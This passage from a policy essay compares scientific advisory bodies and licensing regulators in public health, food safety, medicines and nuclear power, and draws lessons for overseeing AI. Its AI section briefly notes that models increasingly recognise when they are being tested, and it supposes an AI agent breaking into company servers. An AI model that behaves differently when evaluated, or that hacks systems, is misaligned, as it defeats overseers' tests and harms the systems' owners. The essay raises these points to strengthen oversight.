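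The duties for a small open model are fairly light. If the developer publishes the weights under a free licence and earns nothing from them, it need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Someone who adapts another developer's model normally becomes responsible as a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Open developers lose these concessions once their model enters the Act's strictest category, and then have the same safety duties as companies that keep their weights private.

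## How government scientific advice has performed in other fields

Officials deciding whether to approve a training run before it began would rely on a forecast, and governments usually get their forecasts from scientific advisers. AI advisory bodies are too new to have much of a record, but advisers on disease, food and medicines have a long one. Later inquiries have closely examined some of their decisions, including what the advisers knew at the time.

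### Masks and airborne spread

In February 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did not recommend masks for healthy people. At the end of the month the Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, wrote on Twitter that masks were "NOT effective" in protecting the general public, but that health workers needed them. The World Health Organization (WHO) also saw no reason for healthy people to wear masks, and it announced as a "fact" that Covid-19 was not airborne. Both organisations changed their advice in stages.

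| Date | Organisation | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2020 | WHO | Covid-19 is not airborne |
| 3 April 2020 | CDC | Wear cloth face coverings in public where it is hard to keep a distance |
| 6 April 2020 | WHO | No evidence that masks protect healthy people in the community |
| 5 June 2020 | WHO | Governments should encourage fabric masks where the virus is spreading widely and people can't keep apart |
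| 9 July 2020 | WHO | Airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms can't be ruled out |
| 18–21 September 2020 | CDC | Posts a warning about airborne spread, then withdraws it as a draft published in error |
| 5 October 2020 | CDC | Airborne spread beyond six feet sometimes happens |
| 30 April 2021 | WHO | People can catch the virus by inhaling it, including at a distance in badly ventilated rooms |
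| 7 May 2021 | CDC | Inhaling the virus is one of the main ways people catch it |
| 23 December 2021 | WHO | Uses the word "airborne" in its public explanation of how the virus spreads |

The CDC changed its advice on masks in about five weeks, and the WHO followed two months later. The CDC cited new evidence that people without symptoms could infect others, but some of the warning signs were older. Nearly half of the infected people on the cruise ship *Diamond Princess* had no symptoms when tested in February.

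Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known adviser on infectious disease, later acknowledged that officials had also feared hospitals would run out of masks. A shortage is a good reason to ask the public to leave masks for nurses, but it isn't evidence that masks don't work. Officials mixed a decision about supply with a claim about effectiveness, so when the advice changed in April, many people took it as proof that the experts had misled them.

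The later advice was also stated more confidently than the evidence allowed. In a trial in about 600 Bangladeshi villages, Jason Abaluck, Mushfiq Mobarak and colleagues found that promoting masks reduced symptomatic infections by about 9%. Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, published a review of trials in 2023 and was unsure whether promoting masks made any difference. The most defensible advice in March 2020 would probably have been that masks might help somewhat, that nobody knew how much, and that hospitals needed them first.

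The WHO took nearly 21 months to go from denying that Covid-19 was airborne to calling it airborne. Early evidence against its position came from a choir practice in Washington state on 10 March 2020, attended by 61 people. One of them was already ill, and 52 of the other 60 probably or certainly caught Covid-19. The CDC published its study of the outbreak in May. In July, 239 scientists backed an open letter asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread.

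The delay was partly due to an old rule of thumb among infection-control specialists, who generally treated only particles smaller than 5 micrometres as airborne and assumed that larger ones soon fell to the ground. Physicists and engineers who study aerosols knew that much larger particles can float across a room, but few of them sat on the committees that wrote the guidance. Practical concerns may also have contributed, because accepting airborne spread would have meant recommending close-fitting respirators that many hospitals didn't have. Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's chief scientist at the time, said in 2022 that the organisation should have acted much earlier on the available evidence.

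The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026) reports that Britain's initial guidance on infection control in hospitals was flawed because its writers assumed that the virus spread by contact and failed to consider how far it also spread through the air. The Hazards Campaign (2026), which wants legally enforceable protection for health workers, says a mistaken belief in droplet spread remained in official guidance for more than fifteen months. The inquiry recommended broadening the membership of the body that writes this guidance.

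### How Britain's pandemic advice was made

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) gives British ministers a single statement of scientific advice in a crisis. It met 105 times about Covid-19 between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed. Hallett (2025), the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, found in its report on decision-making, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, that the advice was of high quality, and saw no need for fundamental change. But she also described several ways the process had narrowed what ministers heard.

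Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Sir Christopher Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, chose the first participants with SAGE's secretariat. Vallance admitted a tendency to appoint people who were already "known". Modellers from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the group that forecast the epidemic. Leon Danon, a modeller from Bristol who took part, thought this made its advice less robust. At first the group had almost no contact with the behavioural scientists, although the course of the epidemic depended heavily on how people behaved.

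The advisers also guessed at what politicians would accept. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, told the inquiry that his group had been slow to study lockdowns in detail and spent too little time on them in early March 2020, because he wasn't sure such radical measures were politically acceptable. Ministers therefore had less analysis of a lockdown when they needed it, though none of them had ruled the option out.

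Until the middle of March, the plan was to slow the epidemic with milder restrictions. According to the BBC, Vallance later said scientists had been "wrong" to think they could apply such measures precisely enough to produce a manageable wave of infections. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than the government had estimated, but the compulsory lockdown did not begin until 23 March. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, modelling shows that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave.

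That figure is best taken as a rough estimate. Witnesses told the inquiry that epidemic models typically treat people's behaviour as constant unless the government intervenes. If the modellers behind the estimate assumed the same, they may have missed some of the changes people made on their own.

SAGE's minutes gave ministers a consensus view and usually left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist, thought this steered policy in a particular direction. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, replied that a prime minister faced with several opinions would ask which expert to believe and then act on one person's view. Hallett largely agreed with Van-Tam. By one participant's estimate, reaching a consensus took at most two extra days, and it produced advice that several disciplines had already tested. But the minutes only occasionally recorded how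 confident the group was, and Hallett wants future minutes to record this and explain the main uncertainties.

For the first four months of the UK's Covid-19 response, outsiders couldn't check the advice of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), because officials' established practice was to keep its minutes private until an emergency was over. Meanwhile, ministers said they were "following the science", or something similar, at 15 of the 30 press conferences held between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Sir David King, a former chief scientific adviser, responded by setting up a rival group, Independent SAGE, which gave its advice in public. The government published SAGE's minutes on 29 May, and by the end of April 2021 it had released 684 SAGE papers and minutes, according to the UK government.

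Many of the scientists suffered abuse once publication made their names known. Whitty warned that the best people might refuse to advise if they or their families became targets, but he still thought publication should be the default. The government did not publish its economic advice, which may have given the public the mistaken impression that science alone decided policy. SAGE had no economic equivalent, and the Treasury never produced an overall estimate of the cost of a lockdown or of going without one.

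Politicians were responsible for some of the failures. Vallance's diary describes Boris Johnson, the prime minister, as "bamboozled" by the science. In the autumn of 2020 ministers used draft worst-case scenarios to justify a second lockdown. When events turned out differently, the press and some politicians attacked the modellers for a bad forecast, although the modellers had described what would happen under stated assumptions without predicting that those assumptions would hold. Ministers had also rejected sound warnings by then, imposing weak restrictions in England in September. The inquiry found that a short lockdown around that time might have shortened or even prevented the one that began on 5 November.

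Better advice would therefore not have been enough. A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) argued that nobody had offered a convincing alternative to SAGE, and that many critics misunderstood its role, which was to advise, not decide. Hallett's proposals would keep SAGE but make it more open, with a public register of experts who can apply to take part and routine publication of its advice. The UK government broadly agreed with her recommendations in March 2026.

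### BSE and the reassurance about beef

In November 1986 government vets in Britain identified a new, fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), which newspapers called mad cow disease. Cattle were catching it from feed that contained the remains of other animals. In 1988 ministers asked four scientists, none of whom specialised in this family of diseases, to assess the danger. The Oxford zoologist Sir Richard Southwood led the group.

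Southwood's group reported in February 1989 that BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if this judgment was wrong. The group reasoned largely from scrapie, a similar disease that sheep had carried for more than two centuries without apparent harm to the people who ate them. That was a reasonable starting point, but nobody had shown that BSE came from scrapie or would behave like it. Diseases of this kind can take ten years or more to produce symptoms, so the absence of recognisable human cases in 1989 was little evidence that the beef was safe.

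Politicians repeated the reassurance about BSE but left out the warning. In May 1990, after a pet cat died of a disease similar to BSE, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, tried to feed his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. The chief medical officer told the public that beef was safe to eat. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain illness, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The new form has since killed 178 people in Britain.

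Lord Phillips, a senior judge who led a public inquiry, reported in October 2000 that ministers had not lied, because they believed the risk was remote. But they were so anxious to prevent a panic that they ran a campaign of reassurance, which he called a mistake. For years, officials had cited Southwood's report as though it had scientifically established that the risk was remote, when it offered only a provisional opinion.

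Phillips thought that most of the government's precautions were sensible, though some came late and officials enforced them poorly. Southwood's group had recommended keeping the riskiest organs out of baby food only, but in November 1989 the government went further and banned them from all human food, which was probably one of the most valuable measures of the whole episode. Southwood said in 1996 that his group had considered a wider ban but thought the agriculture ministry would never accept it. The advisers had misjudged what was politically possible, as the Covid modellers did in 2020.

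False reassurance also weakened the precautions. Slaughterhouse workers and inspectors who believed beef was safe had little reason to be thorough, and in 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to some carcasses that had been passed as fit to eat.

Correction took seven years, mainly because the disease develops so slowly, but secrecy also contributed. In the first half of 1987 the ministry restricted what its scientists could publish about the new disease, and outside epidemiologists later struggled to get its data on the epidemic. The ministry was also responsible for promoting British farming, so it had a reason not to want bad news.

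### Vaccine decisions under pressure

Advisers performed well under time pressure during the approval of the first Covid-19 vaccines. In the autumn of 2020 President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November. The FDA drafted guidance asking companies to follow at least half of their trial volunteers for two months after the final dose, which made an application before the election very unlikely. The White House held up the guidance, but on 6 October the FDA published the same standard in the papers for a meeting of its outside vaccine advisers. The White House then dropped its opposition.

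The FDA's advisers met on 10 December to consider the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech. About 44,000 people had taken part in the trial, half of whom received a placebo. The vaccinated group had 8 cases of Covid-19 and the placebo group had 162, an efficacy of about 95% (1 − 8/162 ≈ 0.95). The FDA had published its own analysis two days earlier, and anyone could watch the meeting online. The committee voted 17 to 4 in favour, with one abstention, and some members doubted that there was enough evidence for 16- and 17-year-olds. The FDA authorised the vaccine the next day.

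No trial of that size could detect very rare side effects. In the spring of 2021, doctors began reporting heart inflammation, mostly in young men after the second dose. Government advisers reviewed the reports at a public meeting on 23 June and concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risk, and the FDA added a warning two days later. The correction took only a few months because doctors had a system for reporting side effects and officials were checking the reports for patterns.

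Britain approved the same vaccine on 2 December 2020, before any other country. Its medicines regulator saved time with a "rolling review", in which manufacturers submitted data as they produced it instead of waiting for the trials to end. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's hearing transcript *14 January 2025* (2025) summarises expert evidence which found that this did not make the vaccines or the trials any less safe or effective. In *Module 4 Chair’s Statement*, Hallett calls vaccines and the discovery of an effective treatment two of the pandemic's success stories. Vaccines harmed some people, but she praised the "prompt action when any problem was identified", as quoted in Newswav's *Covid inquiry*.

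The vaccine advisers had an easier question than SAGE did in March 2020. SAGE had to advise on policy for a whole society using a few weeks of unreliable figures. The vaccine advisers were judging one product for one purpose, with results from a large controlled trial and a standard the FDA had set before anyone saw those results. The regulators could also demand the underlying data.

### How often the FDA follows its advisers

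The FDA is free to ignore its advisory committees, so its record offers a rare chance to measure how much expert advice counts. A 2023 study by Daval, Teng and colleagues in *JAMA Health Forum* examined 409 meetings of its committees on human drugs from 2010 to 2021. The agency's eventual decision matched 88% of 298 votes. It approved 97% of the new drugs that received a favourable vote and 33% of those that received an unfavourable one.

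An earlier study by Zhang, Schwartz and Ross found a different pattern of disagreement. It examined advisory committees across the FDA from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from their recommendations 22% of the time, and in about three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than its advisers. The two studies covered different products and counted outcomes differently. Daval and colleagues followed drugs until late 2022, so some of the disagreements they counted may be drugs that the FDA first refused and later approved on better evidence.

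Neither figure shows how often the advisers were right. A committee and an agency can agree on a mistake, and an agency that overrules its advisers may have good reasons. The FDA also decides which products to send to a committee and what questions to ask. It has consulted committees less often over time, holding 50 drug meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021.

The best-known disagreement concerns aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. In November 2020 none of the 11 advisers voted that one positive trial was adequate evidence of its effectiveness, given that a second trial had failed. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 on the different ground that it removed a protein from the brain, which it judged reasonably likely to help patients. Three advisers resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who co-wrote the Daval study. The manufacturer gave up the drug in 2024. Because the committee had voted in public,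 the public could see that the FDA had overruled it and could judge the agency's reasons.

### The dismissal of the US vaccine committee

A separate committee, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), advises the CDC on who should receive which vaccines. It once corrected a mistake quickly. In 1998 the FDA licensed a vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea, and the committee recommended it for infants. By July 1999 doctors had reported 15 cases of a dangerous bowel obstruction in vaccinated babies. The CDC suspended the recommendation that month, and the committee withdrew it in October.

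On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. He said that conflicts of interest had made the committee a rubber stamp for vaccines. Research by Genevieve Kanter and colleagues, published in *JAMA* that August, suggests that this charge was largely out of date, because the share of members reporting a conflict had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024.

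Kennedy named eight replacements within two days and added others later. In December 2025 the new committee voted to stop recommending that all newborns receive a hepatitis B vaccine. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children. Medical societies sued, and on 16 March a federal judge, Brian Murphy, blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees, set aside the new committee's votes and halted the January changes. Murphy found that Kennedy had broken a law requiring advisory committees to be balanced, and had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026).

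The administration appealed only the block on the 13 appointees. At the hearing on 6 October, the chief judge of the appeals court said Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block them. Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* also reported the judges' doubts. The committee had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings. The government's lawyers said it had too few members to issue recommendations, including on flu shots.

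Vaccine policy continued without it. In August, President Trump signed an executive order calling for doctors to give childhood vaccines at separate visits. Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026) reported that Kennedy was also recruiting for a second vaccine committee, which had last met in 2024.

The law on balanced committees gave the court grounds to set aside the new advice, but the court could not restore the old committee's expertise. Other experts partly filled the gap. The American Academy of Pediatrics publishes its own vaccine schedule, and several groups of states now issue joint recommendations, so parents may hear different advice from their doctor and from the federal government.

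### The same weaknesses in advice about AI

Advisers on AI could easily repeat Southwood's mistake of treating a lack of evidence of harm as reassurance. If a developer reports that a new model showed no dangerous behaviour in testing, a minister may repeat this as "the model is safe". But models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a clean result may be as poor a guide to later behaviour as the absence of human cases was to the risk from BSE in 1989. Advisers can reduce the risk of false reassurance by stating the highest failure rate consistent with the test results, which a minister would find harder to present as a guarantee.

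Some mistakes about AI will come to light much sooner than the danger of BSE did. When an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, the victim may notice within days, so a reassurance about hacking could be proved wrong quickly and publicly. Harms that build up slowly, or that appear only when people give a model more responsibility, could stay hidden for years.

The habit of advising only what seems feasible may be an even bigger problem in AI. President Trump opposes a slowdown, and advisers who want to remain useful to his administration might not study a long delay in releasing models. Hallett's remedy for Britain included telling scientists more about the government's aims and limits. Edmunds would then not have had to guess, but this could also discourage advisers from examining anything beyond those limits. Her other suggestion, a menu of options, works better here if the government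 asks for analysis of options it currently dislikes, because preparing a plan that goes unused does much less harm than needing one and not having it.

Membership is harder to broaden in AI than in public health. SAGE could have recruited modellers from a dozen other universities, but far fewer people have tested a frontier model, and many of them have worked for the same handful of companies. Excluding everyone with such ties would deprive an advisory body of much of the relevant experience, but a body that includes them may share the industry's blind spots. Experience with Covid-19 suggests also recruiting from outside the field. Engineers and physicists had knowledge about airborne spread that the advisers lacked, and fraud investigators, bank security staff or people who study industrial accidents may have similarly useful knowledge about AI agents.

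The problem of secrecy applies most strongly to AI. Outsiders could challenge the WHO because they had their own evidence. The choir outbreak was public, and any aerosol laboratory could measure how far particles travel. An outsider who doubts an official statement about an unreleased AI model usually has no evidence to check it against. Publishing an advisory group's minutes would help less than it did with SAGE if the minutes rely on company records that nobody else is allowed to see.

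Open models trail closed ones by only a few months in hacking, so independent researchers could use them to test official claims about what AI of that level can do, after a much shorter wait than the WHO's 21 months. But researchers could not use open models to find out what happened during a closed model's training, or whether its developer ignored a warning.

Governments could copy parts of the vaccine process for AI by setting the standard for a test before seeing the results, publishing the analysis before the advisers meet, and letting the advisers vote in public. The large controlled trial is harder to imitate because vaccine researchers could count infections in two similar groups, but there is no agreed way to count the disasters an AI model might cause. The FDA could also refuse a vaccine if the company withheld data, whereas the American and British AI testing bodies depend on companies'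 cooperation.

That dependence would make it harder to recover from a purge of AI advisers. The paediatricians could publish a rival vaccine schedule because decades of trial results were already in medical journals. AI experts dismissed by a government would normally lose access to companies' models and records, and the government would have the only official account of what those records contained.

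## How licensing regulators have performed in other fields

A licensing regulator's mistakes take effect at once, whereas a minister can ignore an adviser's bad advice. The regulator can let through something harmful (a false approval) or hold back something beneficial (a false delay). A stricter standard usually means fewer false approvals and more false delays.

### Weighing the two errors

Let *p* be the chance that a product is harmful, *H* the loss from approving a harmful product, and *D* the loss from holding back a safe one. The expected loss is *pH* from approving the product and (1 − *p*)*D* from holding it back, so a regulator should hold it back when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or equivalently when *p* > *D*/(*H* + *D*). If approving a harmful product is fifty times as bad as holding back a safe one, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

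| Loss from a false approval, compared with a false delay | Hold the product back if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times | 9% |
| 50 times | 2% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |
| 10,000 times | 0.01% |

Nobody can estimate to within a hundredth of a percentage point the chance that a new AI model is harmful. If the possible harm is large enough to put the decision in the bottom row, two officials who agree on every test result may still disagree about the licence, because one guesses that the chance is 0.005% and the other guesses 0.05%.

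Even when an agency knows the numbers, it has reasons to be stricter than the formula. Suppose *H* is 50, *D* is 1, and the agency must decide on 1,000 products, each with a 1% chance of being harmful. Approving them all leads to about ten disasters and a total loss of 500, while holding them all back leads to a loss of 990. But the victims of the ten disasters can testify to Congress, while most of the people who lose from the delays never find out that a product would have helped them. FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt complained in 1974 that Congress had held countless hearings on drugs the agency had approved and none on its failure to approve one. If officials feel only a tenth of the loss from false delays, their threshold in this example falls from 2% to 0.2%.

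People affected by a regulator's delays can draw attention to them. In October 1988 more than a thousand AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency sped up its procedures for serious illnesses. An AI developer with a large publicity department could easily draw attention to a delayed model, though it would probably talk more about its own losses than about those of future patients or customers.

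### Medicines

Thalidomide is the most famous case of a regulator avoiding a false approval. A German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, many of whom had severely shortened limbs, before the company withdrew it in November 1961. In September 1960, an American firm had applied to sell it in the United States. US law then allowed a drug to go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, kept returning the application as incomplete.

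Kelsey was worried about nerve damage in adults and wanted better data. She did not foresee the birth defects, but evidence of them arrived from Europe while the company was arguing with her. The delay was especially valuable because other countries were already using the drug, and there would have been no such evidence if they had all waited too.

The American firm had still distributed more than 2.5 million tablets through over 1,000 doctors as an "investigation", which needed no approval, and the FDA counted 17 affected babies in the United States. Congress closed this gap in 1962 by requiring companies to notify the FDA before testing a new drug on people and allowing the agency to stop a trial. The same law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

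Critics soon argued that the new law wrongly delayed too many drugs. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half since 1962, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. The pharmacologist William Wardell found what he called a "drug lag" between the United States and Britain, with nearly four times as many drugs available only in Britain as only in the United States.

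Practolol, one of Wardell's examples, shows how hard it is to tell which error a regulator has made. Wardell argued that this British heart drug could save thousands of American lives a year. British doctors then discovered that it damaged some patients' eyes and scarred the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. American patients had avoided those injuries, but they had waited years for safer drugs of the same type. Some of the drugs that the 1962 law kept out would probably not have helped patients. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products it had let onto the market between 1938 and 1962 without proof that they worked, it judged roughly 30% ineffective.

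A 1992 law reduced the FDA's delays in approving drugs without lowering the formal standard. Companies paid fees, which the FDA used to hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted target dates for its decisions but could still reject drugs. Congress's auditors found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Between 2001 and 2010, the FDA was typically faster than its European and Canadian counterparts.

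Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs later withdrawn at 56,000 years, a deliberately pessimistic figure. But deadlines may have led to some hasty decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of their data, but Carpenter's team maintained that the pattern remained after corrections. The fees also give companies some influence. Industry negotiates them with the agency every five years, and the AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that the fees pay for 65% of the agency's work.

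Serious safety problems can emerge after a drug is approved. Of 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, 71 later needed a serious warning, a safety notice or, in 3 cases, withdrawal from the market. The painkiller Vioxx shows how much harm slow correction can cause. The FDA approved it in 1999 after a six-month review, and a large trial in 2000 suggested that it increased the risk of heart attacks. Its maker, Merck, did not withdraw it for that reason until 2004. An FDA scientist estimated that it had caused at least 88,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

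The FDA's standard may be too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others. By convention, a trial may have no more than a 2.5% chance of passing an ineffective drug by luck. In their working paper *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) note that this sort of convention came to medicine from industries such as manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product matters much less. They instead looked for the threshold that would do patients the least expected harm, using American data on how much death and disability each disease causes.

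The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), puts the best threshold for pancreatic cancer between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual one. Most patients will die soon without an effective drug, so they lose little by trying one that fails. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best threshold is between 1.2% and 1.5%. The working paper also gave thresholds of 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

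These percentages measure how often a useless drug would pass a trial, not how likely a particular drug is to be harmful, so they aren't comparable with the 2% in the earlier calculation. They also depend on simplifying assumptions, such as that an ineffective drug always has side effects. Still, they make it hard to call the FDA too cautious or too reckless in general. Draft FDA guidance now discusses Bayesian statistics, the approach behind these estimates, as the main basis for judging whether a drug is safe and effective.

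### Nuclear power

Critics of AI licensing who claim that regulation stopped nuclear power are referring to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has licensed American reactors since 1975. The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, notes that only two reactors began operating in nearly 40 years under the licensing process that a new rule updated in March 2026. In a 2025 order, President Trump accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" and of ignoring the risks of the energy sources that people used instead.

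Part of the slowdown came before the NRC existed. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970, when the Atomic Energy Commission was in charge. The commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, could also err by being too permissive. In 1956 it permitted a new type of reactor near Detroit although its safety advisers said there was too little information to conclude that the plant could run safely. Part of the fuel later melted, though no radiation escaped.

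Utilities had stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission became much stricter after the accident. It suspended new operating licences for almost a year and stationed two inspectors at every plant. The first unit at Beaver Valley, also in Pennsylvania, took six years to get from construction permit to operating licence, and the second took thirteen.

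The best evidence against the simple claim that Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensing prevented new reactors comes from the 2000s, when high energy prices revived interest in nuclear power. By 2010 utilities had applied to build 28 reactors, and the NRC's budget had grown from $669 million in 2005 to more than $1 billion to handle the work. The agency licensed 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018, but utilities finished only two, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Longstreth and colleagues attribute the collapse largely to cheap shale gas and weak demand for electricity after the 2008 recession, along with shortages of skilled workers and suppliers.

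A licence can still be worth little if the rules attached to it make the plant too expensive. Two studies have tried to separate regulation from other causes of high costs. In one of them, *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found that indirect costs such as engineering services and supervision caused 72% of the rise in the cost of a standard American plant between 1976 and 1987. Many of those costs had some connection to safety rules, but poor management also contributed. In surveys from the period, construction workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools, materials or other crews.

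Eash-Gates and colleagues studied a nuclear plant's containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radiation in after an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30% of the increase to direct interference with construction by safety inspectors and similar staff. That figure excludes indirect effects of regulation, such as design changes that companies made partly for safety. It also may not apply to the rest of the plant, since the building's direct costs were only 3–4% of the whole plant's cost in 1976 and 1987.

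Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, modelled the difference between a well-run American project and a typical one, both finishing in 1987. The typical project took 26 months longer and cost $1.31 billion more, including interest. They divided the blame as follows.

| Responsible party | Share of extra cost | Share of delay |
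|---|---|---|
| Designers and managers | 40.6% | 27.8% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% | 19.1% |
| Regulator | 22.2% | 13.0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% | 40.1% |

The model attributes all rework caused by incomplete designs to the regulator, which may overstate the regulator's role. But both plants it compares had to satisfy the NRC, so it leaves out whatever the rules added to the cost of every plant. The regulator's true share could therefore be higher or lower than 22%.

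The Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, concedes that the effects of rules are hard to separate from those of management and design. In its view, the worst cases were those in which new standards arrived during construction and builders had to redo finished work. Some of the standards had good reasons behind them, such as the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which burned through a room full of electrical cables. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* blames American policy because construction costs rose in the United States but not in several other countries. That comparison is suggestive, but Eash-Gates and colleagues warn that independently checked figures are largely missing for China, Japan and South Korea, which have built quickly.

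The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) supervision of working reactors improved more clearly than its licensing did. In the 1990s critics accused it of being both too harsh and too lenient. In a 1994 survey by consultants working for the utilities, 41% of plant employees said the agency had retaliated when they didn't do what inspectors asked. Three years later Congress's auditors faulted it for tolerating declining safety at some plants. After a senator threatened to cut its budget by a third, the NRC tested a new system at eight reactors and adopted it everywhere in 2000. The system grades each problem by its importance to safety, so a serious fault brings a stronger response than a paperwork error. The industry praised it, as did a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the agency.

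Licensing has changed quickly since Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024. The act directed the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily and lowered fees for developers of advanced reactors. Trump's order added fixed deadlines, including 18 months for a decision on building and operating a new reactor, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). In March 2026 the NRC gave the reactor company TerraPower a construction permit after 18 months instead of the planned 27. In *The Urgency of NRC Reform* (2026), Greenwald, who leads a group that promotes nuclear power, credits recent improvements partly to "mundane but important practices" such as disciplined project management.

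Hearings on objections to a licence often took years. Under a new rule, they will start while NRC staff are still reviewing the application, rather than afterwards, and most should finish in about a year (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). The agency is also limiting its independent safety committee to new or important problems (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The NRC has announced another rule that lets a company rely on tests of the same design that the Energy Department or the military has already authorised.

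It is too early to know whether the faster reviews are as good as the slow ones, since a construction permit doesn't allow a reactor to run. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, that the agency would miss a deadline rather than approve something unsafe. Longstreth and colleagues support faster licensing but warn that too much reorganisation can slow an agency down.

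### Recombinant DNA

Nuclear regulators often tightened their rules after builders had committed their money. Biologists who combined DNA from different species, by contrast, started with strict rules and later relaxed them. In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments, because nobody knew whether bacteria carrying foreign genes could spread disease. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions.

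The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American academic biology, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976 with the help of its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. The guidelines banned six kinds of experiment, including any that put genes for powerful toxins into bacteria. They assigned the rest to four levels of laboratory security based on estimated danger. The riskier experiments also had to use bacteria that scientists had weakened so that they would be unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

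Local committees at each university checked most proposals, and the national committee dealt with new or difficult ones. The national committee was formally advisory, but researchers who ignored the guidelines could lose their NIH grants, so its approval worked much like a licence for anyone who depended on those grants. Private companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

Scientists then tested the fears. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, infectious disease specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become an epidemic germ, because it had largely lost the ability to live in the human gut. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH inserted the DNA of a mouse virus into weakened bacteria and fed them to mice, under the highest level of security. The mice did not become infected. The NIH exempted about a third of experiments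 from the guidelines in 1979 and moved most of the remaining work with the standard strain to low security the following year. By 1982, diabetics had insulin made by genetically altered bacteria.

By the usual measures, the NIH's regulation of recombinant DNA research went well. No known epidemic came from the research, and the strictest rules lasted less than three years. But the lack of disasters doesn't show that the precautions prevented any, since the experiments may have been safe all along. The NIH also had a conflict of interest, because it funded the research it regulated. When the government revised the guidelines, it enlarged the NIH's advisory committee and gave more seats to people from outside science.

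The system was weaker at collecting reports of harm. In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The NIH then asked researchers about similar trials and learned of 691 serious adverse events, of which the researchers had promptly reported only 39. The research had moved from bacteria in laboratories to sick people in hospitals, and the committee could learn what was going wrong only if researchers reported it.

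### Embryo research

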